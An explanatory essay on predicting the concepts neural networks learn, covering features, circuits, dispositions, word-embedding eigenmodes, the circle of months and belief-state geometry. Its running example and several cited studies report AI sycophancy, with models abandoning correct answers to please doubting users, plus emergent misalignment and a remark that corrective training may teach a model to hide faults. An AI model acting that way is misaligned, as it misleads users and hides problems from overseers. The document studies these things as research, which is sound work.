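# What it would mean to predict the concepts a neural network learns

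## What is being predicted, and from what

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers use a procedure that searches for good weights over many examples, rather than setting them by hand. The resulting network might label photographs, play a game or hold a conversation. During this process, it learns distinctions that no programmer specified, such as between cats and dogs or between contented and annoyed users. A concept here is, loosely, any distinction a network has learned to make and use.

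Researchers usually find out which concepts a network has learned by training it and then examining it. A theory of training might let them predict those concepts beforehand. But the question "which concepts will this network learn?" is not yet well posed, because at least four different facts about the trained network could count as the answer, and a theory that predicts one of them correctly may get another wrong.

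### How a training run works

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a training run by its architecture, data, task and learning rule, plus a random start. The architecture is the layout of the network: how many layers of simple units it has, and how numbers pass from one layer to the next. The data are the examples. The task, or objective, is a formula that scores how badly the network does on those examples, and the score is the loss. The learning rule says how to change the weights so that the loss falls. In practice it is nearly always some form of gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, and then moves every weight a little way downhill:

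θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is all the weights after t steps, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. The computer repeats this update many times. Developers draw the starting weights at random.

"Nothing about the learning process is hidden," as Simon and colleagues put it. A developer can read the update rule and record every weight at every step. The result is still surprising because the rule acts on an enormous number of weights at once and each step changes the conditions for the next. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) points out that even a network's designers, with full access to the process, may not understand how it learned. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is permanent, since its sources (feedback between steps, sensitivity to the starting weights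 and to the data) are part of how networks learn. Simon and colleagues expect to find regularities beneath the same complexity. *Lecture notes* (2026), an introduction to the theory of feature learning, notes that thermodynamics lets engineers simulate a combustion engine before building a costly prototype, while no comparable theory exists for costly training runs.

The random starting point of a run is its seed. Two runs that differ only in seed can produce different networks, just as a ball on the peak of a gable roof may roll down either side, an example Stein and Raidl use to illustrate such sensitivity. The recipe may therefore not fully determine the outcome of a particular run, so it is sometimes fairer to ask for a forecast of what most seeds would produce.

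### One assistant, four predictions

Suppose a company wants to turn a language model, a network trained to continue text, into an assistant. Users rate each answer thumbs up or thumbs down, and the learning rule changes the weights to make answers like the approved ones more likely. Users sometimes dispute a correct answer, and an assistant that then agrees with them may well get more approval than one that stands by its answer.

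The example is invented but plausible. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it pleased users at the expense of accuracy or good judgment, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. The company thought several changes had combined to cause the sycophancy, so the ratings may not be the only cause.

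Back to the invented assistant. The run has not started yet, and a forecaster writes down four predictions:

- The network will encode "this user is displeased".
- A particular pathway will carry that signal to the answer.
- The assistant will agree with users' false claims 15% of the time.
- Displeasure will sway the assistant only when the facts are uncertain.

The prediction about encoding concerns a feature, which is a property of the input that a network encodes in its internal activity. As the network processes a message, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions. A feature is often a direction in that space. For example, if a direction encodes a user's displeasure, points farther along it correspond to more displeased users. A feature can also be a curved surface. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study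 of the varieties of sycophancy, states the usual working assumptions that high-level concepts correspond to directions and that many of them share overlapping parts of the space. Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition.

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out a computation on features. In the assistant, one part might detect displeasure in the user's last message, another might move that information to the position where the answer begins, and a third might make the answer more likely to open with an apology.

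The 15% figure describes a behavioural disposition, which is what a trained network tends to do across a stated range of situations, without reference to its internals. The range is part of the disposition, so 15% on school chemistry and 15% on medical advice are different dispositions.

The last prediction on the list is about a decision-influence, an internal computation that makes some choices more likely in certain contexts. This is more specific than predicting a disposition, because it identifies something inside the network that affects the choice and the conditions under which it does so. Unlike a circuit prediction, it doesn't specify the wiring. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner call such an influence a shard. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes their proposal that human values consist of shards, which reinforcement builds up.

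### How the predictions come apart

To check the feature prediction, a researcher would probably fit a probe, a simple model that estimates some property from a network's activations, typically by taking a weighted sum of them and converting it to a probability. If the probe works on conversations it was not fitted to, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, though the network may not use it.

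In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) ran this test on something close to the displeasure case. They gave models that take speech as input the same spoken tasks in a neutral voice and in a mildly frustrated one, and they could inspect the internals of two of the models. Given both recordings of a task, a probe on the part of the network that processes sound picked out the frustrated one 67% of the time in one model and 69% in the other, where guessing would give 50%. At the position where the answer begins, these figures fell to 61% and 54%, and the 54% was no better than chance. When the wording was neutral, the models almost never labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated, and the voice had no detectable effect on how many tasks these two models got right. The signal was faint to begin with, since human listeners judged the voice correctly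 in only 65% of cases. The results still support a prediction that the network will encode frustration in the voice, but not a further prediction of a strong pathway from that encoding to the answer.

Knowing that a network will strongly encode something does not tell us where in the network that information can be used to control behaviour. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a user doubts a correct answer and the model either keeps it or abandons it. In the small model Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the main stream of activations distinguished the two outcomes with 99.6% accuracy. The researchers then tried steering, which means pushing the activations along the probe's direction while the model runs. Steering the main stream gave erratic results. It worked much better in a small set of attention heads, components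 that move information from one position in the text to another, where it raised the share of correct answers after a challenge from 42.6% to 53.6%. These heads attended disproportionately to the user's expressions of doubt. The information was therefore readable in many places but gave good control over behaviour in only a few.

What a model encodes can similarly differ from what it outputs. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that a sycophantic model still represents the correct answer internally and overrides it.

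A forecast can also be right about the behaviour but wrong about the pathway that produces it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has one set of representations for the emotion of whoever is speaking and a separate set for the emotion of the other party. While the assistant is answering, the other party is the user, so the second set comes close to representing "this user is displeased". Yet the model also became more sycophantic when the researchers strengthened directions for "loving", "happy" or "calm", which lie closer to the speaker's own emotion. Steering shows that these directions can raise sycophancy, but not how much of the model's everyday sycophancy they explain. Still, the result suggests how the invented assistant could agree with false claims exactly 15% of the time because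 training had made it warmer towards everybody, with the displeasure signal contributing nothing.

An experiment illustrates the difference between a disposition and a decision-influence. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same multiple-choice question many times (100 for most models) and counted the model as certain if its answer never varied. Then they suggested a new, wrong option and recorded whether the model switched to it. On business questions, Gemma 3 27B switched 14.5% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 13.3%, so a forecast of "about 14%" would be right for both. But the switching rate differed much more with certainty for Llama (10.0% when certain, 53.6% when uncertain) than for Gemma (14.1% when certain, 17.4% when uncertain).

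The arithmetic behind this is simple. If u is the share of questions on which a model is uncertain, c its switching rate when certain and d its rate when uncertain, then

overall rate = (1 − u) · c + u · d

and many combinations of u, c and d give the same total. Llama's figures imply that it was uncertain on only about 8% of these questions. Put it to work where it is uncertain half the time and, if c and d stay put, its overall rate rises to about 32%, while Gemma's reaches only about 16%. A forecaster could therefore get Llama's two conditional rates right and still miss the overall figure badly by misjudging what users would ask.

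Guo and colleagues found evidence of a decision-influence by measuring behaviour under different conditions, but they did not locate one inside the network. The word "only" in the forecaster's last prediction would be false for all seven models they tested, because each sometimes switched when certain.

The four predictions are not fully independent. If a pathway carries a displeasure signal to the answer, then the network must encode displeasure somewhere along it. Inferring the feature from behaviour is less certain. An assistant might back down whenever a message contains "are you sure?" and have no general representation of displeasure. In ordinary chats, it would be hard to distinguish from an assistant that does have one. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, raises the same difficulty for networks that classify images. Where a person sees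 an aeroplane, the network may have picked up a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

Better tools reduce this problem but don't remove it. A probe can find only a property that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require labels. It rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and researchers treat these items as candidate features. They name an item by looking at the inputs that activate it most, but two different names, such as "annoyed user" and "the phrase 'are you sure'", may fit those inputs equally well.

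We can distinguish such rival descriptions by how the network behaves out of distribution, that is, in situations unlike those it was trained on. For example, the assistant's response to a user who expresses displeasure in unfamiliar slang, or who cheerfully asks "are you sure?", would show which distinction it had learned. Out-of-distribution behaviour has some regularity. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied models that misbehave broadly after training on narrowly harmful examples. They measured each test prompt's distance from the harmful training data in the activations of the original model, before the harmful training. The trained models misbehaved more on prompts closer to that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour across 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering).

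### Why anyone wants to know beforehand

A prediction here is a claim about a trained network, fixed before the training run and based only on a stated set of information, though what belongs in that set is open to argument. People who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, want such predictions partly because inspecting a network after training mostly finds the problems somebody thought to test for. OpenAI's evaluations of the sycophantic update generally looked good, but none of those run before release tracked sycophancy. With a forecast that identified the risk, the company would at least have known which test to build. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *Alignment Forecasting* that auditing is slow and expensive, that it requires creating the misaligned model first, and that repeated corrective training may teach a model to hide a fault it still has.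 They asked forecasters whether a given dataset would make a given model worse on one of 16 failure modes, including sycophancy. Leading language models, asked directly, scored 0.48 to 0.65 at ranking the cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a purpose-built forecaster scored 0.80. These results cover only small training runs and multiple-choice tests, so for now forecasting can supplement audits but not replace them.

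### Five views of the right target

People who want a predictive theory disagree about which of these things it should predict. Some favour features, arguing that the statistics of the data determine much of what a successful network has to encode. Others favour circuits, because a list of what a network encodes leaves out how the network uses it. A third group would predict dispositions directly. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach with 298 maze-running agents from 190 different training pipelines, trying to predict each agent's preferences among objects from its pipeline alone. Advocates of decision-influences, including those in the *Shard Theory* research programme, want to relate the choices made in training to the values a system ends up with. The most cautious position is to predict only aggregate statistics, such as the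 average loss on new data, and make no claim about any single concept. Simon and colleagues come closest to this position, since they expect the emerging theory to deal mainly with such coarse quantities.

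## The case for predicting features: what the statistics of the data determine

A developer has the training data before the run begins and can measure its statistics, such as how often two words appear near each other. For some simple networks, these statistics are enough to calculate which features training will produce, in what order they will appear and how they will be arranged in activation space. This is the main reason to try to predict features. A forecaster who could do the same for the assistant could calculate whether the network would encode the user's displeasure, rather than guess, while the company was still deciding whether to train it.

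The networks in question are much simpler than an assistant, so the case depends on how far the results carry over.

### Broad distinctions come first

The oldest results concern deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Ordinary networks put a nonlinear step between layers, for example replacing every negative number with zero. Without that step, a single layer could compute anything that a stack of layers computes, but the extra layers still change how the network trains. In a network with two layers, their weights multiply each other, so each layer's progress depends on the other's and the equations of training become nonlinear. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved these equations exactly in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. Their solutions have the long plateaus and sudden improvements that researchers had seen in simulations of ordinary networks.

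Five years later the same three researchers applied the solution to concepts. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), a network receives the name of an item (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and learns to output its properties, such as whether it can move, fly or swim. Everything this network can learn is in a table of correlations between items and properties. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits the table into a sum of modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the items with a pattern across the properties, and has a strength s that measures how much of the table it explains. One mode is positive for the canary and the salmon and negative for the oak and the rose. Its property pattern contrasts moving with having roots, so the mode in effect separates animals from plants. Weaker modes separate the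 bird from the fish and the tree from the flower.

During training each mode grows independently of the others:

a(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a(t) is how much of the mode the network has learned by time t, a₀ is its tiny starting value, and τ sets the unit of time. The curve is S-shaped. It stays near a₀ for a while, climbs quickly and levels off at s. Setting a(t) to s/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half of the mode:

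t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, a broad distinction of strength 3 reaches half strength at about t = 1.33, and a fine one of strength 1 at about t = 3.45. At t = 2 the network has learned 98% of the broad distinction and 5% of the fine one, so for a time it can tell animals from plants but hardly a bird from a fish. This order depends on having two layers. In a one-layer network, every mode reaches half strength at about t = 0.69, whatever its strength.

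The formula also predicts temporary mistakes. Once the network has learned the category "animal" but not yet the distinction between birds and fish, it treats the salmon as a generic animal. Because some animals fly, its estimate that a salmon can fly rises for a while before it falls.

Saxe and colleagues also worked out when a network learns a category at all. Suppose K_o items tend to share K_f properties, within a dataset of N_o items and N_f properties. Members of the category have each shared property with probability p, and elsewhere properties occur with probability q. The coherence of the category is

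C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] · K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

and the network learns the category only if C is above 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the part in square brackets equals 1. A category of 40 items and 40 properties then has a coherence of about 1.26, and the network learns it. One with 30 of each has a coherence of 0.71, and the network misses it completely. A forecast of this sort is coarse, but "this will be learned and that won't" is already something a developer could use.

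Even for linear networks, the solution assumes small starting weights, slow learning and roughly uncorrelated inputs. It gives each item's position along each mode inside the network only up to a rotation, so it can predict how the concepts lie relative to one another but not which unit will respond to birds.

The features a network learns depend on the task as well as the data. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated that a single training step in a very wide linear network adds one component to each layer's measure of similarity between examples. This component is aligned with the answers the network has to give. It grows with depth in proportion to ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6, where ℓ is the layer number, so it is 14 times as large in the third layer as in the first. It helps on new examples if the inputs vary strongly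 along some direction and the answers depend on that direction. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the new features never outperform a well-tuned method that keeps the original ones.

### When a concept has a single direction

The probes and steering experiments of the previous section assumed that a concept corresponds to one direction in activation space. In July 2026, Yang, Saxe and Latham published a theory of when training produces such a direction, in *How are linear representations learned?* They considered pictures that differ in shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). The network's average activations for red squares minus those for red circles give the direction of "shape" among red things. The same subtraction for blue pictures gives the direction among blue things. The cosine of the angle between these two directions is called α. If the directions agree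 perfectly, α is 1, and a probe fitted to red pictures has the best chance of working on blue ones.

What spoils the agreement is an interaction between the two concepts, a mode that groups red squares with blue circles. Let ν be the strength of this interaction divided by the strength of the shape mode, with one value, ν_x, for the inputs and another, ν_y, for the answers. For a two-layer linear network, Yang and colleagues proved that α ends at

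α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

If ν_x is 0.25 and ν_y is 0.04, the square root of their product is 0.1 and α ends at about 0.82. If the answers have no noise (ν_y = 0), α ends at 1 however noisy the inputs are.

The endpoint depends only on the data and the task, but the path to it also depends on the size of the starting weights. If they are very small, α can rise almost to 1 and stay there for a very long time before sinking to its final value. A developer who stopped training in that period would find a much cleaner concept than the endpoint formula gives. So a forecast needs the starting scale and the length of the run as well as the data. It also needs the type of nonlinearity. With ReLU, a common step that sets negative values to zero, clean answers no longer guarantee a perfect direction. In the balanced case that Yang and colleagues could solve, clean answers guarantee one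 only if ν_x is at most 1.

The predicted trends held in small image networks that break most of the theory's assumptions. Across 20 seeds, smaller starting weights gave a higher peak α, and greater depth gave a higher final α. The theory also implies that ReLU-like steps make concept directions less consistent. Yang and colleagues tested this in Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, by switching off one such step just before the point of measurement. The directions became more consistent for all 18 concepts they tested, each of the form "the same word in another language" and represented by 80 word pairs. Probes were at least as accurate as before on 17 of the concepts, though the average gain was only about one percentage point.

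### From word counts to word vectors

Researchers designed the datasets of animals and coloured shapes. For natural text, the best-developed theory concerns word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that related words have similar vectors. Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns these vectors by going through a corpus. It raises the dot product of two words' vectors (the sum of the products of matching entries) when the words appear near each other, and lowers it for pairs drawn at random.

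Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, made two simplifications. They replaced the word2vec loss with an approximation that is accurate while the vectors are small, and they chose a convenient weighting of word pairs, which plays down very common words much as word2vec's own tricks do. Write P_i for the frequency of word i, P_ij for the frequency with which words i and j appear together, and x for the dot product of their vectors. The contribution of the pair to the loss becomes

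x²/4 − (M_ij/2) · x = ¼(x − M_ij)² − ¼M_ij²

where

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)]

The last term of the loss does not depend on the vectors, so training can only bring each dot product as close as possible to M_ij, the normalised co-occurrence of the two words. Unrelated words would co-occur with frequency P_i P_j, which gives an M_ij of 0. If the words co-occur three times as often as that, M_ij is 1. If they never co-occur, it is −2, the lowest possible value.

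A vocabulary of 25,000 words gives a matrix M with 25,000 rows and columns. Vectors with, say, 1,000 entries cannot reproduce all of it, so training has to compromise, and a classical theorem identifies the best compromise. It is to keep the strongest eigenmodes. An eigenmode is a pattern φ across the vocabulary that M only rescales, so that Mφ = λφ, and λ is its strength. The learned vectors are then

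entry μ of the vector for word i = φ_μ(i) · √|λ_μ|

up to a rotation, as with the animals. The network also learns the modes one after another, strongest first, along the same kind of S-shaped curve. Researchers already knew that word2vec in some way compresses a matrix of co-occurrences, but not which of the many possible compressions it settles on.

This is about as close as anyone has come to fully predicting learned features from natural data, and it needs only word counts and a few settings of the training run. When Karkada and colleagues trained the simplified model on two billion tokens (roughly, words) of Wikipedia, its features, learning curve and scores on standard tests were close to those of real word2vec. Each of its strongest features corresponded to a recognisable topic. But for an arbitrary weighting of word pairs, nobody knows which compression training finds, and finding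 the best one is computationally intractable in general.

Large language models learn to predict the next token from everything before it, rather than to place pairs of words. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends the argument to this task. It uses a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each context, puts a 1 wherever the word follows the context at least once, and centres the matrix by subtracting averages. The model again learns the strongest modes first. In a toy dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", the first mode separates animals from plants. Many single modes mean nothing to a person, but people can often interpret combinations of a few. For example, one sign on the first mode picks out animals, adding a sign on a second mode narrows them to mammals, and adding a sign on a third narrows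 them to cats. This extension relies on a large assumption, that the model can give every context whatever vector suits it best, unconstrained by its architecture.

### Why the months form a circle

Calculating eigenmodes normally takes a computer, but for some families of words they can be worked out by hand. The result explains why the twelve months lie in order on a circle in the activations of language models.

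*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from a regularity in text. How often two months appear together depends, to a good approximation, only on how far apart they are in the year. January appears with February about as often as November appears with December. If the months are numbered from 0 to 11, C(d) is the normalised co-occurrence of months d steps apart, counting December and January as neighbours. In a table of these values with a row and a column for each month, each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

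Now try a wave as a candidate eigenmode, giving month j the value cos(2πkj/12), where k is the number of full waves in a year. Multiplying by the table gives, for month i,

Σ_d C(d) · cos(2πk(i − d)/12) = cos(2πki/12) · Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12) + sin(2πki/12) · Σ_d C(d) sin(2πkd/12)

The last sum is zero, because C is the same for d months forward and d months back while the sine changes sign. What remains is the original wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenmode, and the constant is its strength:

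λ_k = Σ_d C(d) · cos(2πkd/12)

The same steps work for a sine wave and give the same λ_k, so the modes come in pairs of equal strength, except for the constant pattern and the wave that alternates every month. For k = 1, month i has the coordinates cos(2πi/12) and sin(2πi/12), both multiplied by the same amount, so the months lie on a circle. The circle comes entirely from the symmetry, and the corpus affects only its size relative to the other waves.

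That size can be calculated too. In the Wikipedia counts, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance, as e^(−distance/σ), where the whole year has length 2. With many evenly spaced dates, the amplitude of the wave that goes round n times a year is, up to a scale common to all the waves,

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

With σ = 0.5, which corresponds to three months, a₁ is about 0.54 and a₂ about 0.30, so the once-a-year circle is nearly twice as wide as the next one. A plot of the two strongest components looks like a circle. Adding a third component bends it into a saddle, which researchers compare to a Pringle.

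The same reasoning applies to other families. Historical years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve with ripples. The names of American states form a bent sheet, on which the strongest components vary slowly across the map. This also explains why a simple probe can read a date or a location from a model's activations. The slowly varying components carry most of the information about position, so a weighted sum of a few of them estimates it fairly well, and each additional component improves the estimate.

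### The tests

Karkada and colleagues fitted σ to counts from 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia and compared the resulting curves with word embeddings and with activations in the language model Gemma 2 2B. The circle of months and the open curve of years appeared in both. For the states, they assumed that co-occurrence depends only on distance on the map, and found similar slow variation in word embeddings, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma. The theory seems to get the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves right, but it usually gets their absolute size wrong because the real matrix has many negative eigenvalues that the simple version leaves out.

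Some of the misfits are what we should expect if the symmetry of the text produces the shape. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that those years are no longer interchangeable with others. Other misfits have nothing to do with the statistics of language. Gemma reads numbers digit by digit, so it represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 as similar. Its strongest component for the states mostly separates two-token names, such as New York, from one-token names, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

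In a further experiment, they removed the evidence that the derivation uses. To imitate a corpus in which no sentence contains two months, they set every month–month entry of the matrix to zero, the value for unrelated words. The months still formed a circle in the right order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. (They left out May, which is mostly a verb in English text.) This happens because the time of year affects many other words. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" appears more with August. These words produce a strong seasonal mode across the whole vocabulary, and changing 144 entries of an enormous table barely affects it. Vectors as long as the vocabulary could in principle have reproduced the zeros, but shorter ones keep only the strong modes, including the seasonal one. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, whereas the number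 words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

A forecast of the feature doesn't depend on a few sentences, so small errors in the counts should not make it wrong. But for the same reason, a developer who tried to keep a concept out of a model by deleting the sentences that state it most directly would probably fail, at least for concepts that affect the use of as many words as the seasons do.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theory from shifts along a line or around a circle to symmetries of any kind, including rotations of a sphere, which it applied to the stars. Its clearest new example is music. Moving every note of a chord up by the same interval turns C major into D major, and a suitable reflection turns major chords into minor ones. If these operations don't change how often two chords appear together,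 the 24 major and minor chords must lie on interleaved circles, one for the majors and one for the minors. In Bach's 371 chorales, the symmetry accounts for 82% of the variation in the table of chord co-occurrences, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much. The leading circle is the circle of fifths, which other researchers had already found in chord embeddings learned from popular songs.

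Storan and colleagues rotated the predicted positions to align them with the actual ones, then measured the fit by the cosine between the two. A cosine of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Test | What the prediction used | What they compared it with | Mean cosine | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months in a Wikipedia extract | Counts averaged by distance | Eigenmodes of the same counts | 0.96 | 0.35 |
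| Chords in Bach's chorales | Counts averaged by symmetry | Eigenmodes of the same counts | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Chords in ChordBERT, a small transformer | ChordBERT's activations, averaged by symmetry | ChordBERT's activations | 0.91 | 0.29 |

### How much of this is prediction?

These scores are high, but they measure less than one might think. As the middle columns of the table show, the first two rows involved no network. The "embeddings" there are eigenmodes of the count matrix, and the prediction is the eigenmodes of the same matrix after smoothing. The cosine of 0.98 therefore shows that Bach's use of chords is very nearly symmetrical. The claim that a trained network would arrive at those eigenmodes is separate and rests on the earlier comparison with word2vec. Storan and colleagues point out that the symmetry mathematically guarantees the chord structure.

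ChordBERT is a real network, but the prediction for it used numbers from the network's own activations, and the researchers picked the layer where the pattern was strong. Nobody could have made that prediction before training. The result still shows that the same symmetry governs a network with a quite different design.

Two other results come closer to a forecast. In one, Storan and colleagues estimated the symmetrical pattern from some of the chorales and compared it with the eigenmodes of chorales they had held back. With 12 chorales, the symmetrical version reached a cosine of 0.89, while the raw counts needed about 50 to do as well, so knowing the symmetry reduces the data needed. The other result is the comparison with Gemma, which tested a prediction made from Wikipedia statistics on a separately trained network. The prediction used nothing from inside that network, although the researchers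 knew from earlier work that the circles were there.

An obvious objection is that the proofs cover only word embeddings, not language models. Karkada and colleagues reasonably reply by citing evidence that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones, so what the models learn later builds on a structure that pair counts have already shaped. And if the same circle appears in word2vec-like models and in Gemma, it more likely comes from the text than from either design. (Waves also appear in networks trained on modular arithmetic, where the symmetry comes from the task.) The reply is convincing for months and years, where the match has been observed. For other concepts it remains a hypothesis, and the digits and two-token names show that aspects of a model's design can also appear in the strongest components.

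A harder objection is that people had to choose the examples. Somebody had to decide that the twelve months belong together, put them in order and check that their statistics were symmetrical before the theory could supply a shape. The theory therefore predicted the form of a concept that people had already named, not that the network would have the concept. Storan and colleagues accept this. They chose months, chords and stars because the symmetry was demonstrably present, and they expect many families of words to lack one. Karkada and colleagues reply in part by pointing to other candidates, such as colour, temperature and age, whose representations in language models also form smooth curves or surfaces. They add that there is still no explanation of this type for the shapes of concept hierarchies, such as kinds of animal.

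The objection has less force against the earlier results. The eigenmodes of the full co-occurrence matrix can be computed without anyone choosing a list of words. The calculation returns all of them in order of strength, and people name them afterwards. The same is true of the animal–plant mode. The coherence threshold predicts whether a network will learn a category at all. The trade-off is that the general calculation yields thousands of unlabelled patterns, while the elegant formulas apply to a few families that somebody has picked out.

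Displeasure, the feature the forecaster wanted to predict for the assistant, is a difficult case for either version because a user can be displeased without using words such as "annoyed", "frustrated" or "disappointed". Those words appear in similar contexts, so a forecaster could expect the network to place them near one another. But "Are you sure?" may be a challenge after one answer and an innocent question after another, and a table of word pairs has the same entry for both uses.

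Karkada and colleagues found a small example of this problem in the word "May". When a language model reads the word alone, its representation lies off the circle of months because "may" is also a verb. When the model reads "The month of the year is May", the representation moves closer to its place on the circle with each layer. The co-occurrence theory explains the circle but not this correction, which depends on the preceding words.

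## The case for predicting features: what a good predictor must keep track of

A language model can correct its reading of "May" because the earlier words are available to it. This suggests that we can also forecast features by working out what a good predictor would need to retain from the earlier words and expecting the network to encode it. A predictor that treats two opening passages alike will make avoidable errors if they tend to continue differently, but it loses no accuracy if they continue in exactly the same ways.

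*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) precisely defines the information a good predictor needs as a belief state, which is a summary of the text so far that can be used to predict all later text as well as the full history can. Nobody can calculate a belief state for English, so most of this research uses artificial text from a process simple enough to analyse exactly.

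### A belief updated by hand

The usual choice is a hidden Markov model, which has a small number of hidden states. At each step it produces a visible symbol and then moves to another state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the symbols can't be certain of the state, but can assign a probability to each possible state. This set of assigned probabilities is the observer's belief state.

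Suppose a user is either contented or displeased. A contented user sends a curt message 20% of the time and a displeased one 60% of the time. After each message the mood persists with probability 0.9 and flips with probability 0.1. The observer starts at 50–50, and the first message is curt:

- contented and curt: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10
- displeased and curt: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

Dividing the second number by the total of 0.40 gives a probability of 0.75 that the user was displeased when writing. The user's mood may change before the next message, so the probability for that message is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. A second curt message raises it to 0.80, and a polite one after that lowers it to 0.63. If the polite message had come first, the probability would have ended at 0.76. The probability therefore depends on the order of the messages, which a simple count of curt and polite messages does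 not capture.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the same update for any number of states:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the row of current probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table for the symbol x. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that state i produces x and moves to state j. The denominator is the sum of the new numbers, so dividing by it makes them sum to 1.

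### The fractal

Their main test used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. Each state has a most likely symbol, which it produces about 77% of the time, and the process has a 90% chance of staying in its current state at each step. A belief about the three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each new symbol moves the possible beliefs towards one corner and squeezes them into a smaller, distorted copy of the whole pattern. Since this happens at every step, the copies contain further copies and the beliefs form a fractal. Anyone with the three tables can draw this fractal before training a network.

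The researchers trained a small transformer, the design behind most language models, to predict the next symbol. Its training data did not include the hidden states. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the three probabilities from the 64 activations in the transformer's final layer. The probe's output reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A fit with 64 inputs might produce a pattern that isn't really there, so the experiment included several controls. A probe fitted to 20% of the data did about as well on the other 80%. When the beliefs were shuffled among the sequences, leaving the fractal itself unchanged, the probe put all the points in the centre of the triangle. The pattern also sharpened gradually during training, so it did not simply come from the architecture.

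Mess3 is nevertheless an easy case because its beliefs can be calculated from the next-symbol probabilities, as *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains. From the tables, the probability of A is 0.114 + 0.659 × (the belief in A's state), so a network that outputs the right probabilities must have something equivalent to the belief just before its output.

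A second process in the 2024 experiments avoids this problem. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. Once an observer has worked out where the pattern starts, the second bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first one was, but the third depends on both. A good predictor must therefore retain the first bit even though it doesn't affect the next prediction. The network did retain this information. Distances between its representations closely followed distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed distances between next-symbol probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). But this belief was spread across layers, and no single layer represented it well.

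These results were not mathematically inevitable. A recurrent network carries forward only a running summary of earlier symbols, so to predict optimally, it must keep everything relevant to the future in that summary. A transformer can look back at the earlier symbols themselves, so the claim that it also keeps such a summary is a hypothesis. The beliefs also didn't have to be represented linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs.

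### How close training gets

The formula gives the beliefs of a perfect predictor, which no trained network is. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, June 2026) reports how closely networks approach those beliefs with more training. As 16 transformers trained on Mess3 for ten million steps, ten times as many as in the original experiment, their excess prediction error and the probe's error both fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. The shared decline doesn't show that better beliefs caused the better predictions.

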